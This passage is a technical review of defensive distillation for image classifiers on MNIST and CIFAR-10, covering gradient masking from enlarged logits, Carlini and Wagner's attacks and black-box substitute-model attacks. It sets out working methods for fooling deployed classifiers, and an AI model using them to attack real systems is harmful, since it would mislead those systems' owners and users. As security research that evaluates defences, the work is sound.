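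At $T = 1$, the second network still trains on the first one's probabilities, but without any softening. This barely helped on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded slightly more often than on the undefended network. The protection appeared only as the temperature rose. That could mean soft labels help once they are soft enough, or that the temperature interferes with the attack and the labels hardly matter. A network trained on hard labels at $T = 100$ and then used at $T = 1$ would have helped separate these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

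Papernot and colleagues noticed that the success rates level off at high temperatures, and they suggest this is because the probabilities can't become much more even. The highest probability for an image averaged 0.72 at $T = 1$, 0.14 at $T = 20$ and 0.11 at $T = 40$, and ten equally likely classes would each get 0.1. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of their procedure, in which training on hard labels pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 at whatever temperature the network uses.

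Accuracy on unaltered images changed little. The MNIST network lost less than 1.28 percentage points at every temperature, and the CIFAR-10 network lost at most 1.37 and sometimes gained. At $T = 20$, the accuracies were 99.05% and 81.39%, but errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images rose from 49 to 95.

### Tiny gradients and the robustness score

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that an attacker would use, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average gradient size was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below $10^{-40}$ for 8. After distillation at $T = 100$, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother around the images.

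In Papernot and colleagues' theory, distillation scales gradients by $1/T$, which would make them 100 times smaller at $T = 100$, but they report reductions by factors of more than $10^{30}$. They ran their computations in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$, so for most images the attack had practically no gradient to work with. Gradients this small are equally consistent with a network that is flat around an image and has no adversarial examples nearby, and with gradient masking, which Biggio and colleagues had encountered two years earlier in their PDF detectors.

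Another result hints at what had happened. Papernot and colleagues averaged the CIFAR-10 network's confidence over the test images, counting each misclassified image as zero. The average rose from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$. Since the network classified 81.39% of the images correctly at $T = 20$, its confidence in its correct answers must have averaged about 99.6%. Probabilities so close to 1 lie on the flat part of the softmax, where its derivatives are close to zero.

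The paper's last measure, robustness, is the mean minimum distortion, expressed as the percentage of features changed. Papernot and colleagues estimated it with JSMA on all 10,000 test images of each dataset. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% without distillation to 13.79% at $T = 20$, though the paper also gives a figure of 14.08%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at $T = 50$. They point out that people begin to misread digits at about the level of distortion reached on MNIST, so an attacker who had to change that much would gain little.

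The MNIST figure probably reflects the attack's limit more than the network's robustness. An average of 14.08% is about 110 pixels, and the attack stops at 112, or 14.3%. At $T = 20$ only 1.34% of attempts succeeded, so for most images there was no successful change to measure. Papernot and colleagues don't state how they counted failures here, but the average most likely consists largely of failed attempts counted at the maximum, as in the 4.44% figure from the earlier paper. If so, it only shows again that JSMA usually failed, and is not an estimate of how far away the nearest adversarial example was.

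### Label smoothing and temperature without distillation

Papernot and colleagues tested whether the information in the soft labels mattered by trying a simpler substitute, label smoothing, which replaces the 1 for the correct class with 0.9 and each 0 with a small constant (0.01 for ten classes). These targets are less extreme than hard labels, but they are the same for every 7, whether or not it resembles a 1. JSMA succeeded in 86% of attempts against an MNIST network trained this way, and in about 1% or fewer against the distilled network. Papernot and colleagues attribute the difference to the relations between classes that soft labels record.

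The smoothed network was probably trained at the ordinary temperature of 1, in which case the comparison changes both the temperature and the labels. With distillation at that temperature, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST, so the defence was no better than label smoothing. Judging by these figures, the temperature contributed more to the defence than the content of the labels.

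Warde-Farley and Goodfellow found that label smoothing gave partial resistance to FGSM. Papernot and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be enough to stop a fast one-step attack but not a stronger iterative one. By the same logic, distillation might stop JSMA but fail against a stronger attack.

Researchers have since returned to temperature without distillation. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, report that training image classifiers at higher temperatures makes them more robust to common image corruptions and to an untargeted multi-step gradient attack. They also see potential benefits from using a higher temperature in adversarial training. Masked gradients could explain the robustness to the attack, though not to the corruptions, which don't depend on gradients. The attack result therefore needs to be checked with an attack adapted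 to large logits before it counts as robustness.

### A second attack, and an attacker who knows about the defence

The 2015 experiments tested only JSMA. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that distillation might still be vulnerable to L-BFGS, FGSM or genetic algorithms, and that other measures of distance deserved study. They thought the defence would probably help in those cases too.

In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel tested defensive distillation against FGSM. They used the same MNIST architecture and attacked all 10,000 test images with $\epsilon = 0.3$. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images against the undefended network, and its success rate fell as the distillation temperature rose, to less than 1.5% at $T = 100$.

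FGSM's low success rate showed that the protection extended beyond attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. It was weaker evidence than a second attack would usually provide, because FGSM relies on the same kind of derivatives as JSMA. If distillation had made these derivatives useless, both attacks would fail whether or not adversarial examples remained. The low success rate is also a little suspicious. The distilled MNIST network at $T = 20$ got about 1% of unaltered digits wrong, so if the network at $T = 100$ was similar and the count of successful attacks includes such digits, a change of 0.3 to every pixel did almost nothing. An attack that doesn't use the distilled network's gradients, such as one that makes its examples on an undefended network, would have been a better check. Papernot and colleagues had themselves cited transferability as the reason attackers don't need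 access to the real model.

In 2015 Papernot and colleagues had gone further and argued that the defence would not start an arms race. They wrote that existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal whatever the model, and that even for an attacker who knew about distillation "it is not clear how he could exploit this". JSMA is a weak basis for that claim. It never reverses a change, only brightens pixels, and relies on derivatives that its designers had already found unreliable when calculated through the softmax. Papernot and colleagues reported no attempt to adapt the attack to a distilled network, so their claim that such an attempt would fail was untested.

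## Why the saliency-map attack failed on distilled networks, and how a small change repaired it

In July 2016, the same month as the FGSM report, Carlini and Wagner published a short paper on why JSMA failed against distilled networks. They rebuilt the MNIST experiment with the same nine-layer architecture and a temperature of 100. Their distilled network classified 99.1% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary one. After a few small changes, the attack reached its target on 96.4% of attempts against the distilled network, up from 0.45% for the original version.

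### How training at a high temperature enlarges the logits

Training at a high temperature $T$ tends to enlarge the logits enough to cancel the division by $T$. If ordinary training would give an image logits of 8 and 2, training at $T = 100$ gets the same loss from logits of 800 and 200. When the temperature then goes back to 1, the softmax receives the 800 and 200 undivided.

Carlini and Wagner checked this by summing the absolute values of each image's logits (the L1 norm). The mean was 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one, about 83 times as large. The sums varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) saw logits grow roughly 15-fold at $T = 30$ in a network trained to tell two digits apart. So the growth follows the temperature only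 loosely, perhaps because training ends before the logits have fully grown.

Dividing the distilled network's mean of 482 by 100 gives 4.8, close to the ordinary network's 5.8. So the distilled network is probably about as confident at its training temperature as an ordinary network is at temperature 1. The same should hold for the first network, which also trains at $T = 100$, so its "soft" labels may be hardly softer than ordinary probabilities. It is therefore doubtful that these labels contribute much to the defence.

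Katzir and Elovici tested this by leaving out the second network. They trained a single network on hard labels at a high temperature and then used it at temperature 1, a comparison the 2015 experiments did not include. They report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 this network was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as one trained with the full procedure. They give no figures, but the result fits the 2015 data, in which distillation at $T = 1$ barely helped.

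### A gradient too small to store

The logits from the example above show what happens to an attack that relies on the probabilities:

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8 and 2 | 800 and 200 |
| Predicted class | First | First |
| Probability of the second class | $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$ | $e^{-600} \approx 10^{-261}$ |
| The same probability as a 32-bit number | 0.0025 | 0 |

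With two classes, the derivative of the second probability with respect to its own logit is the product of the two probabilities. That is about 0.0025 for the ordinary network, which is small but usable. For the distilled network the true value is about $10^{-261}$. A 32-bit number can't represent anything much below $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. (A 64-bit number could hold $10^{-261}$, so part of the protection here comes from the attacker's number format.)

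Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't move the decision boundary. If an alteration to the image changes the ordinary network's logits from 8 and 2 to 4 and 5, it changes the scaled network's from 800 and 200 to 400 and 500, and both networks switch to the second class. If distillation only enlarged the logits, the two networks would have the same adversarial examples at the same distances.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) works out where standard 32-bit code breaks down. The margin is how far the top logit exceeds the others combined (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). Once it passes about 16.6, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient for that class becomes zero. The gradients for the other classes stay nonzero until a margin of about 88.

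These limits are easy to reach after distillation. If the logits have grown 100-fold, a margin of 88 corresponds to a margin of 0.88 in the ordinary network, which is a confidence of only 71%. Any image that the ordinary network classifies with more than 71% confidence would give a gradient of zero for every class.

The lower limit may also explain why JSMA's success fell gradually as the temperature rose. At $T = 2$, the doubled margin exceeds 16.6 only if the ordinary network would be about 99.98% confident, and JSMA still succeeded in 82% of attempts on MNIST. At $T = 10$, 84% confidence is enough, and JSMA succeeded in under 7% of attempts.

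### Why using the logits directly also failed

The version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues used against distilled networks fails because the derivatives of the softmax outputs round to zero. The version they first published avoids this problem by using the logits, but Carlini and Wagner argue that it fails too, because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, the target class 5 and some third class −100. Brightening a certain pixel would add 10 to the target's logit and 15 to the third class's, and leave the correct class's unchanged. The new logits would be 10, 15 and −85, so the target would win. But JSMA rejects this pixel, because it requires the other classes' logits to fall in total and they rise by 15. That rise is unimportant because the third class's probability is practically zero both before and after the change.

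Carlini and Wagner find it surprising that this version works even on ordinary networks, and say that distillation magnifies the problem by making the logits larger. The explanation based on larger logits looks incomplete. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 100 and every pair's score by 10,000, so the attack would choose the same pixels in the same order. If the attack does worse on distilled networks, their logits must differ from ordinary ones in more than size. The short paper gives no separate success rate for this version, so it is unclear how much worse it does, if at all.

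Neither version of the attack is clearly worse on ordinary networks. In their later paper, Carlini and Wagner ran both towards randomly chosen classes, with no limit on the number of changes. On MNIST, the version using logits needed 56 changes on average and the version using softmax outputs needed 45. On CIFAR-10, the logit version needed fewer, with 58 compared to 110.

### The repaired attack

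Carlini and Wagner's repair goes back to the softmax outputs, so that changes in hopeless classes carry almost no weight, and first divides the logits by the distillation temperature:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

In the example, this division turns 800 and 200 back into 8 and 2, which restores the gradient. The attacker divides only in their own calculation, so the attack still has to fool the real network at temperature 1. It can, because each image gets the same label with or without the division.

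They also simplified the choice of pixels. JSMA scores pairs by the product $-\alpha\beta$, and Carlini and Wagner found that the difference $\alpha - \beta$ worked slightly better. Scoring one pixel at a time cost no accuracy, so each round selects

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \left( 2\,\frac{\partial \hat{F}_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat{F}_j}{\partial x_p} \right)$$

where $t$ is the target class and the sum runs over all ten classes.

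The derivatives of the probabilities add up to zero, so the sum drops out and the modified attack picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. For the same reason, it doesn't need to search over pairs, because one pixel never has to make up for another's failure to meet a condition, and the best pair is the two best single pixels. Each round therefore scores hundreds of pixels instead of hundreds of thousands of pairs.

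Dividing by $T$ assumes that the attacker knows the temperature, as a white-box attacker would. Keeping the temperature secret would offer little protection, because an attacker could try a few values and keep whichever works.

At $T = 100$, the repaired attack turned digits into the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average, just under 5% of the image. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner checked that the repaired attack also worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

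Carlini and Wagner warn that comparing these figures is not entirely fair, because they chose their changes to the attack to work on distilled networks. Read literally, the figures would mean that distillation made the network easier to attack. It seems better to compare each network under the attack that suits it. The original JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of attempts on an undefended MNIST network, changing about 32 pixels. The networks and test images differ, so the gap of four pixels means little, but there is no sign of the large gain in robustness reported in 2015.

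### Gradient masking

The network with logits of 8 and 2 and the one with logits of 800 and 200 are a clear example of gradient masking. The nearest adversarial example is equally far away for both networks, and only the way the attacker can find it differs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term for any method that produces a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradient because it copies the label of the most similar training image.

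That paper suggests that distillation reduces gradients near the training images. Katzir and Elovici argue instead that it removes them for every correctly classified input, even those unlike the training data. Carlini and Wagner's measurements favour the second view, because large logits cause underflow wherever the network is confident.

Enlarged logits are a simpler explanation than smoothness for the tiny gradients that Papernot and colleagues measured in 2015, because they produce such gradients without moving the decision boundary. The defence's designers largely accepted the criticism. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) name gradient masking as one of the defence's two failure modes and refer to its "numerical instabilities". Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout.

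Gradients can be masked in this way without distillation or any other additional training. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying a trained classifier's logits by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged but makes its gradients vanish. They found the same problem in another group's CIFAR-10 defence, against which a multi-step version of FGSM was ineffective because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

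Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss that doesn't depend on the size of the logits. For an image with correct class $y$, they use

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give $-6/7$, and so do 800, 200 and 100. The attacker raises this quantity, and once it is positive the network has changed its answer.

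Logits can also be too small for an attack to work well. *Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training*, a later defence, gives some training images more weight than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied that model's logits by 10 before the softmax, which lowered its accuracy under attack by about 11%.

Better softmax code would only partly help. Barron and colleagues' version keeps the gradient of the top class accurate past a margin of 16.6, but the gradient still underflows at a margin of about 88, far below the 600 in the example.

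### Why did FGSM still fail?

The repair did not work for every attack. In their later paper, Carlini and Wagner explain that L-BFGS and FGSM fail on distilled networks for the same reason as JSMA with softmax outputs, and that dividing the logits by $T$ fixes L-BFGS. They report that distillation "still remains effective" against FGSM after the same division, but they give no success rate and were unable to explain why. At this point they cite Papernot and McDaniel's FGSM report of July 2016, which doesn't mention dividing the logits.

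Without the division, FGSM fails because it changes each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and leaves the pixel unchanged when the gradient is zero. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that most of the images FGSM produced for networks distilled at $T = 50$ were identical to the originals, both on MNIST and on notMNIST, a collection of letters. These unchanged images probably account for the suspiciously low success rate in the July report.

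Ross and Doshi-Velez then switched to a targeted version of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Its gradients did not vanish, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the others. Katzir and Elovici, who saw the same result in their two-digit network, explain it using the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit, which is the class's probability minus its label (1 for the class named in the loss, 0 for the rest). When the network is confident and correct, the derivative for the correct class's logit rounds to $1 - 1 = 0$ in the untargeted attack, whereas the derivative for the target's logit in the targeted attack is $0 - 1 = -1$, so rounding does not remove it.

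Their own two-class case shows that they go too far in concluding that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the correct class and $p_2$ that of the other. The untargeted attack follows $p_2(\nabla z_2 - \nabla z_1)$ and the targeted one follows $p_1(\nabla z_2 - \nabla z_1)$. These point in the same direction, and FGSM uses only the signs, so with exact arithmetic both attacks would produce the same image. The targeted attack works and the untargeted one fails only because $p_2$ rounds to zero.

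JSMA is also targeted, yet it fails. Katzir and Elovici attribute this to the part of its score that tries to make the correct class less likely. The part that tries to make the target class more likely also vanishes, because JSMA uses the derivative of the target's probability rather than of its logarithm. In the example, the probability is $e^{-600}$ and its derivative rounds to zero, while the logarithm is −600 and its derivative is about 1.

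The same distinction may reconcile Katzir and Elovici's findings with those of Carlini and Wagner, whose L-BFGS attack was designed to lower the loss for a target class but still found no gradient. Software that stores the probability before taking its logarithm ends up with the logarithm of zero, which it can avoid by computing the logarithm directly from the logits.

None of this explains the case with division, which Katzir and Elovici didn't test. Their analysis suggests that dividing the logits should work, since it brings $p_2$ back into range. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) reports that it did work on a different network, a small one trained with a defence that pushes its units to extreme values, which also saturated the softmax. The network kept 98.0% accuracy under plain FGSM. Accuracy fell to 8.4%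 when Brendel and Bethge scaled down the last layer's outputs to compute the gradient and tested the resulting images on the original network.

Carlini and Wagner's FGSM may have been too weak to be informative. Their version targets a chosen class, and even on their ordinary MNIST network, with $\epsilon$ as large as necessary, it reached a random target for only 42% of images and the hardest target for none. Alternatively, distillation may make the network's response around each image more curved, so that a single straight step fails where an attack with many steps succeeds. Comparing the success rates of FGSM with divided logits on a distilled and an ordinary network trained side by side would help to decide between these explanations.

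## Carlini and Wagner's three attacks, and attacks carried over from undefended networks

Dividing the logits by the temperature made two attacks work again on distilled networks, but the attacker had to know how distillation changes the logits, and the fix didn't work for FGSM. In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner followed their short paper with three attacks that use the logits directly instead of the softmax output, one each for the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances. All three found adversarial examples for every image on distilled networks. Adversarial examples made on undefended networks also fooled distilled ones, so an attacker didn't need the distilled networks' gradients.

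### A penalty on the logits

The L2 attack starts from the same problem as L-BFGS, which is to find the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network give the image $x + \delta$ a chosen wrong label $t$. Carlini and Wagner also replace the condition on the label with a penalty $f$, and minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

L-BFGS used the cross-entropy loss as its penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared this with six alternatives and chose the difference between two logits:

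$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

If the correct class has a logit of 8 and the target a logit of 2, the penalty is 6, and it falls to 0 when the two are level. The constant $\kappa$ determines where the penalty stops falling. With $\kappa = 0$, it stops at 0, so making the network more confident in the target class doesn't reduce it further, and the distance term keeps the image close to the original. With $\kappa = 20$, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit is at least 20 above every other class's.

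A single value of $c$ has to balance the penalty against the distance throughout the search, so the penalty's gradient should stay about the same size. The gradient of a penalty on the target's probability varies too much. When the target's logit is 2 and the other class's is 8, the target's probability rises at a rate of about 0.0025 with respect to its logit. When the two logits are equal, the rate is 0.25, about a hundred times as high.

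Carlini and Wagner measured an even larger difference on real images, from about $2^{-20}$ near the original to $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search is then about half a million times too large at the end, so the search takes the easiest route to the target class, and distance has almost no effect on it. The target's logit, by contrast, rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example.

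In a test on 1,000 MNIST images with random target classes, the attack always succeeded with either cross-entropy or the logit difference, but the average distances were 4.35 and 3.47, respectively. Three penalties based on raw probabilities reached the target in only 44% to 55% of attempts. (The chosen attack averages 1.76 in Carlini and Wagner's main MNIST results, so the distances in this comparison may be squared.)

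Carlini and Wagner also blame the changing gradient for cross-entropy's poor result, but this is less convincing. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, and its derivative with respect to the target's logit is close to −1 at the original image, not close to zero. Another penalty's result also counts against their explanation. The printed formula for that penalty takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, and was presumably meant to be $-\log(2F_t)$. The corrected penalty has the same gradient as cross-entropy, yet the average distance reported for it was 3.58. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, acknowledges that two of the listed formulas are wrong, so the comparison is an unreliable basis for ranking the penalties on ordinary networks.

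On distilled networks the advantage of using logits is much clearer, because the probabilities often round to zero, while logits of 800 and 200 still differ by 600. The gradient of this difference is about 100 times as large as on the ordinary network, so the attack needs a $c$ about 100 times smaller. Its search over $c$ can find this value even if the attacker doesn't know the temperature. When Carlini and Wagner gave L-BFGS this penalty, it no longer failed on distilled networks. The attack code that Carlini (2016) released takes as input a network without its softmax.

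### Valid pixels and the search for c

The altered image must keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam, a standard optimiser that has no built-in way to enforce such limits. They therefore gave each pixel a new variable $w_i$ and let Adam adjust that instead:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$$

The function $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays in its valid range whatever value $w_i$ takes. A $w_i$ of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, while 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02. Clipping the pixels inside the penalty is simpler, but the search can get stuck. If Adam pushes a pixel's value far above 1, small changes to that value no longer affect the clipped image, so the gradient is zero even when a lower value would help.

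The L2 attack then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a value of $c$.
2. Start near the original image and run Adam for up to 10,000 steps to minimise the distance plus $c$ times the penalty.
3. Try a smaller $c$ if the network gives the target label, and a larger one if it doesn't. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search when they compared the penalties.
4. Keep the closest successful image and round its pixels to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file.

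Gradient descent can settle on a poor solution, so the attack also tries several random starting points, no farther from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far. Rounding the pixel values can undo a very small change. When it does, the attack adjusts one pixel at a time until the image is adversarial again, which always worked in the experiments.

On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were larger than necessary. For 70% of images, the smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best one found, and for 98% the distance was within 30%.

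The L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, though none of the three new attacks took more than a few minutes per image. In 2022 Carlini judged the L2 attack too complicated, because each refinement had improved the results by only about 5% and plain gradient descent would have been easier to understand and nearly as good. The 2016 results had already suggested that the $\tanh$ variable helped little, since moving invalid pixels back into range after each step gave an average distance of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 with $\tanh$.

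### Adapting the attack to L0 and L-infinity

The L0 distance counts altered pixels, so it has no useful gradient. The L0 attack instead runs the L2 attack on fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack on all the pixels that it may still change.
2. Estimate how much each pixel's change helped, using the size of the change and the penalty's gradient at that pixel.
3. Return the least useful pixel to its original value and exclude it from further rounds.
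4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then keep the last successful image.

Carlini and Wagner also tried excluding the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the gradient, but this altered 1.5 times as many pixels. JSMA instead adds altered pixels and never undoes a change. The L0 attack can't bring back an excluded pixel, but it chooses new values for all the remaining pixels in every round.

The L-infinity distance depends only on the pixel with the largest change, which makes gradient descent unstable. If two pixels have both changed by about 0.5, a step that shrinks the larger change can let the other grow past it, and the next step may do the reverse. The L-infinity attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$:

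$$\text{minimise } c\,f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds an adversarial example with every change below $\tau$, it lowers $\tau$ by 10% and continues from that example. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below $\tau$. Getting from 1 to about 0.17 takes 17 reductions.

On ordinary networks, the L0 and L2 attacks found much closer adversarial examples than earlier methods. The L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels to turn an MNIST digit into a random wrong class, compared with 45 for the better version of JSMA. For the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, the L2 attack needed a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool.

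The L-infinity attack was only slightly better than a multi-step version of FGSM, with an average distance of 0.16 on MNIST compared with 0.19. For the easiest class on CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse, at 0.0092 compared with 0.0078, so the paper's claim that its attacks are never worse than earlier ones isn't quite right.

### How far the attacks had to go on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at $T = 100$, using the same architectures as the 2015 experiments. The earlier attacks failed on these networks, but the three new ones reached their target in 100% of attempts on both datasets.

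Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the change was, so a 100% success rate means little by itself here. An attacker with no limit on the change could replace a 3 with a picture of an 8. The distances are more informative, and the table gives their averages for random target classes.

| Distance | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
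| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value", which is a fair summary for MNIST. Distillation raised the share of pixels altered from 2.0% to 2.4%, whereas Papernot and colleagues had estimated a rise from 1.55% to 13.79%. JSMA almost never found an adversarial example, although it could change 112 pixels and the average example needed only about a sixth of that number.

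On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity attack needed changes 77% larger on the distilled network than on the undefended one, although Carlini and Wagner write that it performed about equally well on both kinds of network. The L2 distance rose by a similar proportion. For the hardest target class, the L2 distance rose from 0.51 to 0.92 and the L-infinity distance from 0.019 to 0.038. In their short paper, Carlini and Wagner had called distilled networks no more resistant to targeted attacks than unprotected ones, which seems slightly too strong for CIFAR-10.

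Distillation may have helped a little by reducing overfitting, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of validation images. The increase in distance could also be partly an artefact of the attack, because the measured distances are upper bounds and may be further above the true minimum for the distilled network. Comparing several ordinary and distilled networks would show how much the distances vary between training runs.

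Even with the increase, the changes are tiny. An L2 distance of 0.60 is a typical change of about 0.011 in each of the image's 3,072 colour values, or roughly 3 of 256 brightness levels. An L-infinity distance of 0.023 is about 6 levels. A defence that raises the change an attacker needs from 3 levels to 6 gives little practical protection, so Carlini and Wagner's overall verdict still seems right.

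One published figure, which would mean that distillation made the network easier to attack, is probably a misprint. For the easiest class on CIFAR-10, the published average L-infinity distance is 0.002 for the distilled network and 0.0092 for the ordinary one. The smallest possible change is one brightness level, or 0.0039. If the distilled network classified about 80% of the images correctly, as the ordinary one did, each of those images would need at least that much change, so the average couldn't be below about 0.003.

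### Temperature and distance

If softer labels protected a network, adversarial examples should be farther away at higher temperatures. Carlini and Wagner tested this by training distilled MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacking them with both JSMA and the L2 attack. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as it had in 2015. But the average distance to the adversarial examples found by the L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

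This is stronger evidence against the defence than the 100% success rate, because it tests the 2015 explanation directly. The temperature determined whether JSMA could find adversarial examples, but it had no visible effect on how far away they were. Softer labels therefore probably don't explain the 25% increase in L2 distance on MNIST. If they did, the distance should have been smaller at low temperatures.

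The test covers only L2 distances on MNIST. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) cautions against evaluating defences on MNIST alone, because MNIST's security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10. Distillation had its largest effect on CIFAR-10, so repeating the temperature test on that dataset would help to show whether softer labels caused the increase.

### High-confidence examples from an undefended network

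The three attacks avoid the softmax but still use the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner therefore also made adversarial examples on an undefended network and tested them on a distilled one.

Szegedy and colleagues had improved transfer by enlarging the adversarial changes. Carlini and Wagner got a similar effect by raising $\kappa$, which requires the first network to classify the image as the target class with higher confidence. At $\kappa = 20$, that network must assign the target class a probability about 500 million times that of any other class.

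Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The transfer rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and reached nearly 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. They then repeated the experiment with the second network distilled at $T = 100$. The examples still transferred, but the rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

The higher $\kappa$ suggests that the distilled network was somewhat harder to fool, which fits the slightly larger distances that the direct attacks needed on MNIST. How much harder is unclear, because Carlini and Wagner don't report how large the changes were at each $\kappa$. The changes may have been considerable, because a logit lead of 40 is far larger than an ordinary MNIST network produces on an unaltered digit. The experiment shows that distillation doesn't block transfer, but the direct attacks are better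 evidence that small changes are enough to fool the distilled network.

Carlini and Wagner argue that any real defence must prevent transfer, since an attacker could otherwise create adversarial examples on an easily attacked network and reuse them against the defended one. They recommend testing every new defence with both a strong direct attack and high-confidence examples from an undefended network. Weak evaluations have continued to appear, including at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published both defensive distillation and the three attacks. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence accepted there whose accuracy fell to 0% after he changed one line of code.

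### Training a substitute from queries

In Carlini and Wagner's transfer test, the attacker had tens of thousands of labelled digits with which to train a network. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and three colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker can manage with about a hundred images. The attacker sends images to the target network, sees only the label it returns for each one, and trains a substitute on those labels:

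1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Ask the target network to label them.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. Create a new image from each existing one and add it to the set.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat a few times.

In step 4, the new image for an image $x$ with the label $o$ is

$$x + \lambda\,\text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial F_o(x)}{\partial x}\right)$$

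Here $F_o$ is the substitute's output for the class $o$, and $\lambda$ is the step size, usually 0.1. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate the boundary between classes. This resembles query synthesis in active learning, with the target network as the labeller. Random noise didn't work as a source of new images, probably because it looks nothing like the digits the target had learned.

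The team tried the attack on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on MNIST images the team uploaded. The classifier was 94.97% accurate, and the team had no access to its architecture or weights. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, they trained a substitute for six rounds and then used FGSM on it at $\epsilon = 0.3$ to generate adversarial images. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of these images, and 78.72% when the team started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

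The substitutes were poor classifiers, with accuracies of 81.20% and 67.00% on MNIST test images. An attacker can therefore use an inaccurate copy of the target, as long as perturbations in similar directions cause both models to make errors. The choice of architecture had some effect. Against a target that the team trained themselves, nine substitutes had transfer rates between 43% and 76% at $\epsilon = 0.4$, and the substitute with the target's own architecture had the highest rate.

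The attack can also work with few queries. The set of images doubles in each round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds. With 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute, the attack fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of images and one hosted by Google on 88.94%.

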